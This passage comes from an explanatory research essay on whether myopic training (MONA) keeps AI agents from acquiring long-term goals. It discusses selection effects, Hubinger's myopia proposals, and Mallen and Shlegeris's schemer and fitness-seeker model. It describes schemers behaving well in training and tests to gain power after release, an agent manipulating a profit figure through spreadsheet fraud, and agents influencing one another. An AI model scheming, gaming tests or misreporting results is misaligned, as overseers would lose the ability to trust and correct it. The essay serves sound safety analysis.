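Information from earlier tokens reduced the error by 2.05, and myopic training lost only 0.12 of that reduction, or about 6%. Breadcrumbs apparently accounted for most of the benefit. But when the researchers fine-tuned models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, preparation mattered more in the larger ones. Current models are far larger still, and the passages in these experiments were only 64 tokens long, so the 6% figure probably isn't a good guide to current agents.

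The experiment is about preparing information, which a network can do without having any goal. But it is a reason to doubt that a network trained with MONA will process only what the current step needs. MONA stops December's reward from reinforcing the action in March. But if the agent rereads its March messages in December, the December update can still change how the network processes those messages, including what information it stores for later. A single step can also contain thousands of tokens that all share its reward. The agent therefore gets plenty of practice at planning within a step, and it may use this skill to plan across steps too.

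### Choosing agents by their results

Developers can also accidentally bring later results back into training when they choose which agents to keep. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with learners meant to consider only the present.

In one experiment, an agent repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It received these rewards:

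| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers its reward on the next move by 1. With a discount factor of 0, the agent should therefore learn to defect, and with a simple policy-gradient method it almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but the learners often cooperated in large populations. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation more likely.

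Cooperation emerged even when selection took place after every move and was based only on the latest reward, so it didn't require selection over a longer period than the learners considered. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous move too, so it starts from a better position and looks more successful.

A similar effect occurred without any selection when the researchers used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, again with a discount factor of 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. It learned about each action mostly while repeating it, and the reward per move is 0 for repeated cooperation and −0.5 for repeated defection. The agent could therefore estimate cooperation to be about as good as defection, even though switching to defection always gives a higher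 immediate reward.

So a developer can't assume that an agent will act shortsightedly just because its discount factor is 0. The problem is probably less serious when the agent can see its situation. The agent here couldn't see its previous move. If it had, it could have learned that defection brings more reward in both cases. On long tasks, though, agents often can't see everything they did earlier.

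Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that when one cooperates, a different one benefits. This reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level in most setups, but it stayed as high as 20% in one with ten learners. Context swapping didn't work in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training made recommendations more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, so weaker ones may not have been able to exploit the opportunity.

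These were very simple learners. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma was a single number, so it makes little sense to ask what the agent wanted. But selection works even on agents without goals, and it could favor long-term goals in agents capable of having them.

Suppose a developer trains 20 agents with MONA and releases the one that reports the highest profit in December. If each agent has a 5% chance of having learned the spreadsheet fraud by accident, there is about a 64% chance that at least one has, and the developer will probably release an agent that commits it. The developer would have followed MONA in every training run but still chosen an agent based on a profit figure that the agent manipulated. The same thing can happen more slowly if the developer adjusts the training settings after each run to raise the December profit.

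### Would a myopic agent have a reason to deceive?

Evan Hubinger once hoped that myopia could rule out deception altogether. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), he argued that a deceptive model might be hard to detect directly because it would try to hide, and that developers could instead check for myopia, a simpler property that no deceptive model has.

Hubinger suggested a stronger kind of myopia than MONA's. MONA limits which rewards train an action, while Hubinger wanted the model itself to choose its output by a fixed standard instead of by the output's consequences. An overseer would inspect the network's internals for this property throughout training and penalize departures. Approval is compatible with such a model because it rewards one step at a time. But Hubinger also warned that training on approval gives a model an incentive to fool its overseer,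 and perhaps to make its internals harder to inspect. Both would make the overseer's checks less reliable.

Hubinger (2021), in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, argued that a myopic model could still do far-sighted work. For example, an AI whose only goal is to give the answer that a large group of careful people would give would have to reason about distant consequences as they would. But those consequences are not part of its goal, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone to influence them.

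Yudkowsky objected that the work itself requires far-sightedness. If an AI designs a machine that has the intended effects days later, something must have reasoned about those effects, whatever the AI looks like inside. A commenter, dxu, guessing at Yudkowsky's view, added that deception comes from the same kind of reasoning as useful planning, so an imitation good enough to plan well would also copy any tendency to deceive. Hubinger agreed, and answered that developers should have the AI imitate something that wouldn't deceive anyone.

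Richard Ngo asked why an AI trained to imitate far-sighted planners wouldn't acquire their long-term goals, since it has to do their planning anyway. Hubinger conceded that imitation training alone would most likely produce a model with the wrong goal. He claimed that a myopic planner is possible and fairly simple to describe, and he relied on other measures to ensure that training produced one. His argument therefore offers little assurance about MONA, which provides a myopic reward but no way to check what the network has learned.

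In the comments on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*, TekhneMakre argued that a system can be myopic in its training without being myopic in its thinking or its values, and that if it has to understand distant consequences to do its job, it will by default come to pursue some of them. Hubinger replied that this happens "by default but not by necessity."

To predict what the owner will approve of in March, an agent trained with MONA has to understand what the owner hopes for in December. MONA rewards that understanding but doesn't reward the agent for wanting any particular outcome in December. How easily the understanding turns into wanting in a neural network is an empirical question. In a later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued that deceptive alignment is the default outcome. That is consistent with his earlier hope, since myopia was meant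 to be an extra measure to prevent that default.

### Predicting goals from what training selects

Mallen and Shlegeris approach the question by asking which motives would cause an AI to behave in ways that get those motives selected. They identify three kinds that could do equally well in training:

- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or want to be selected.
- *Schemers* want something that being selected makes possible, such as power after release.
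- *Kludges* are collections of narrower motives and habits that together earn high reward.

These agents can behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. In the shop, the first might keep honest books to win the owner's approval, the second to get access to the money later, and the third because it has learned to record each sale as it happens.

Mallen and Shlegeris discuss *process-based supervision*, meaning feedback, such as MONA's approval, that doesn't depend on outcomes. In their model, this supervision makes training less likely to select an AI that wants particular outcomes, but it doesn't change how strongly training selects schemers. A schemer does whatever gets it selected, whether that is making a profit or winning approval.

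This doesn't mean schemers are likely. Mallen and Shlegeris list considerations on both sides. A great many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which might make it more common, though one commenter objected that counting possible goals means little unless we know which ones neural networks tend to learn. On the other side, a schemer has to use some of its reasoning to work out why it should behave, which could put it at a disadvantage. And if all it does in training is earn reward, its original goal may fade from disuse. MONA doesn't obviously change any of these considerations.

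Testing models before release is another form of selection, and it can backfire. Suppose a developer credibly offers an agent a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward will accept, but a schemer that wants to be released will refuse. If developers repeat this test and discard every agent that accepts, they may be left with honest agents and schemers. They then need another way to tell the two apart, such as reading the agents' reasoning or examining the networks directly.

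The model also leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, acknowledges this and says such reflection could turn out to be the main cause of the AI's motives. It also predicts that AIs will influence one another's motives after release as their memory and communication improve. The agents in the July 2026 incident were already persuading one another on their message board. Shortening the optimization horizon in training has no direct effect on goals that agents acquire this way.

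### Testing an agent for hidden long-term goals

Farquhar and colleagues write that an agent trained with MONA won't choose a reward hack it knows about, because it doesn't "care" about the returns from its later actions. The training objective does ignore those returns, but the trained network may still act to increase them. MONA is designed to prevent reward hacking, so it affects scheming only indirectly. It avoids teaching agents to accept a worse score now for a hidden advantage later, a habit a schemer could use.

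The paper's main experiments measured whether agents engaged in reward hacking, not what goals they had. The loan and programming tasks had only two steps, so agents had little future to care about. The gridworld agents had up to 50 steps but no pretraining on human text, so they couldn't have picked up long-term goals from it.

Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a language model with MONA and another with ordinary RL, then giving both copies choices between approval now and some later result. For instance, they could tell the agent that the owner has stopped scoring it, then see whether it tries to keep control of the bank account into the next year. They would also need to test the model before either kind of training, since any long-term goal they found might have come from pretraining. A schemer might recognize the test and behave well, so finding no long-term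 goal would be weaker evidence than finding one.

There is also some dispute about what such a test could measure. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses two ways of attributing goals to AI systems, one based on whether assuming a goal helps predict behavior and the other on finding a matching state inside the model. It concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Mallen and Shlegeris need only the first approach, because they treat motives as a way of predicting what an AI will do and make no claim about its internal mechanisms. The shop's owner would want to predict whether an agent that kept honest books under supervision would continue to do so without it.
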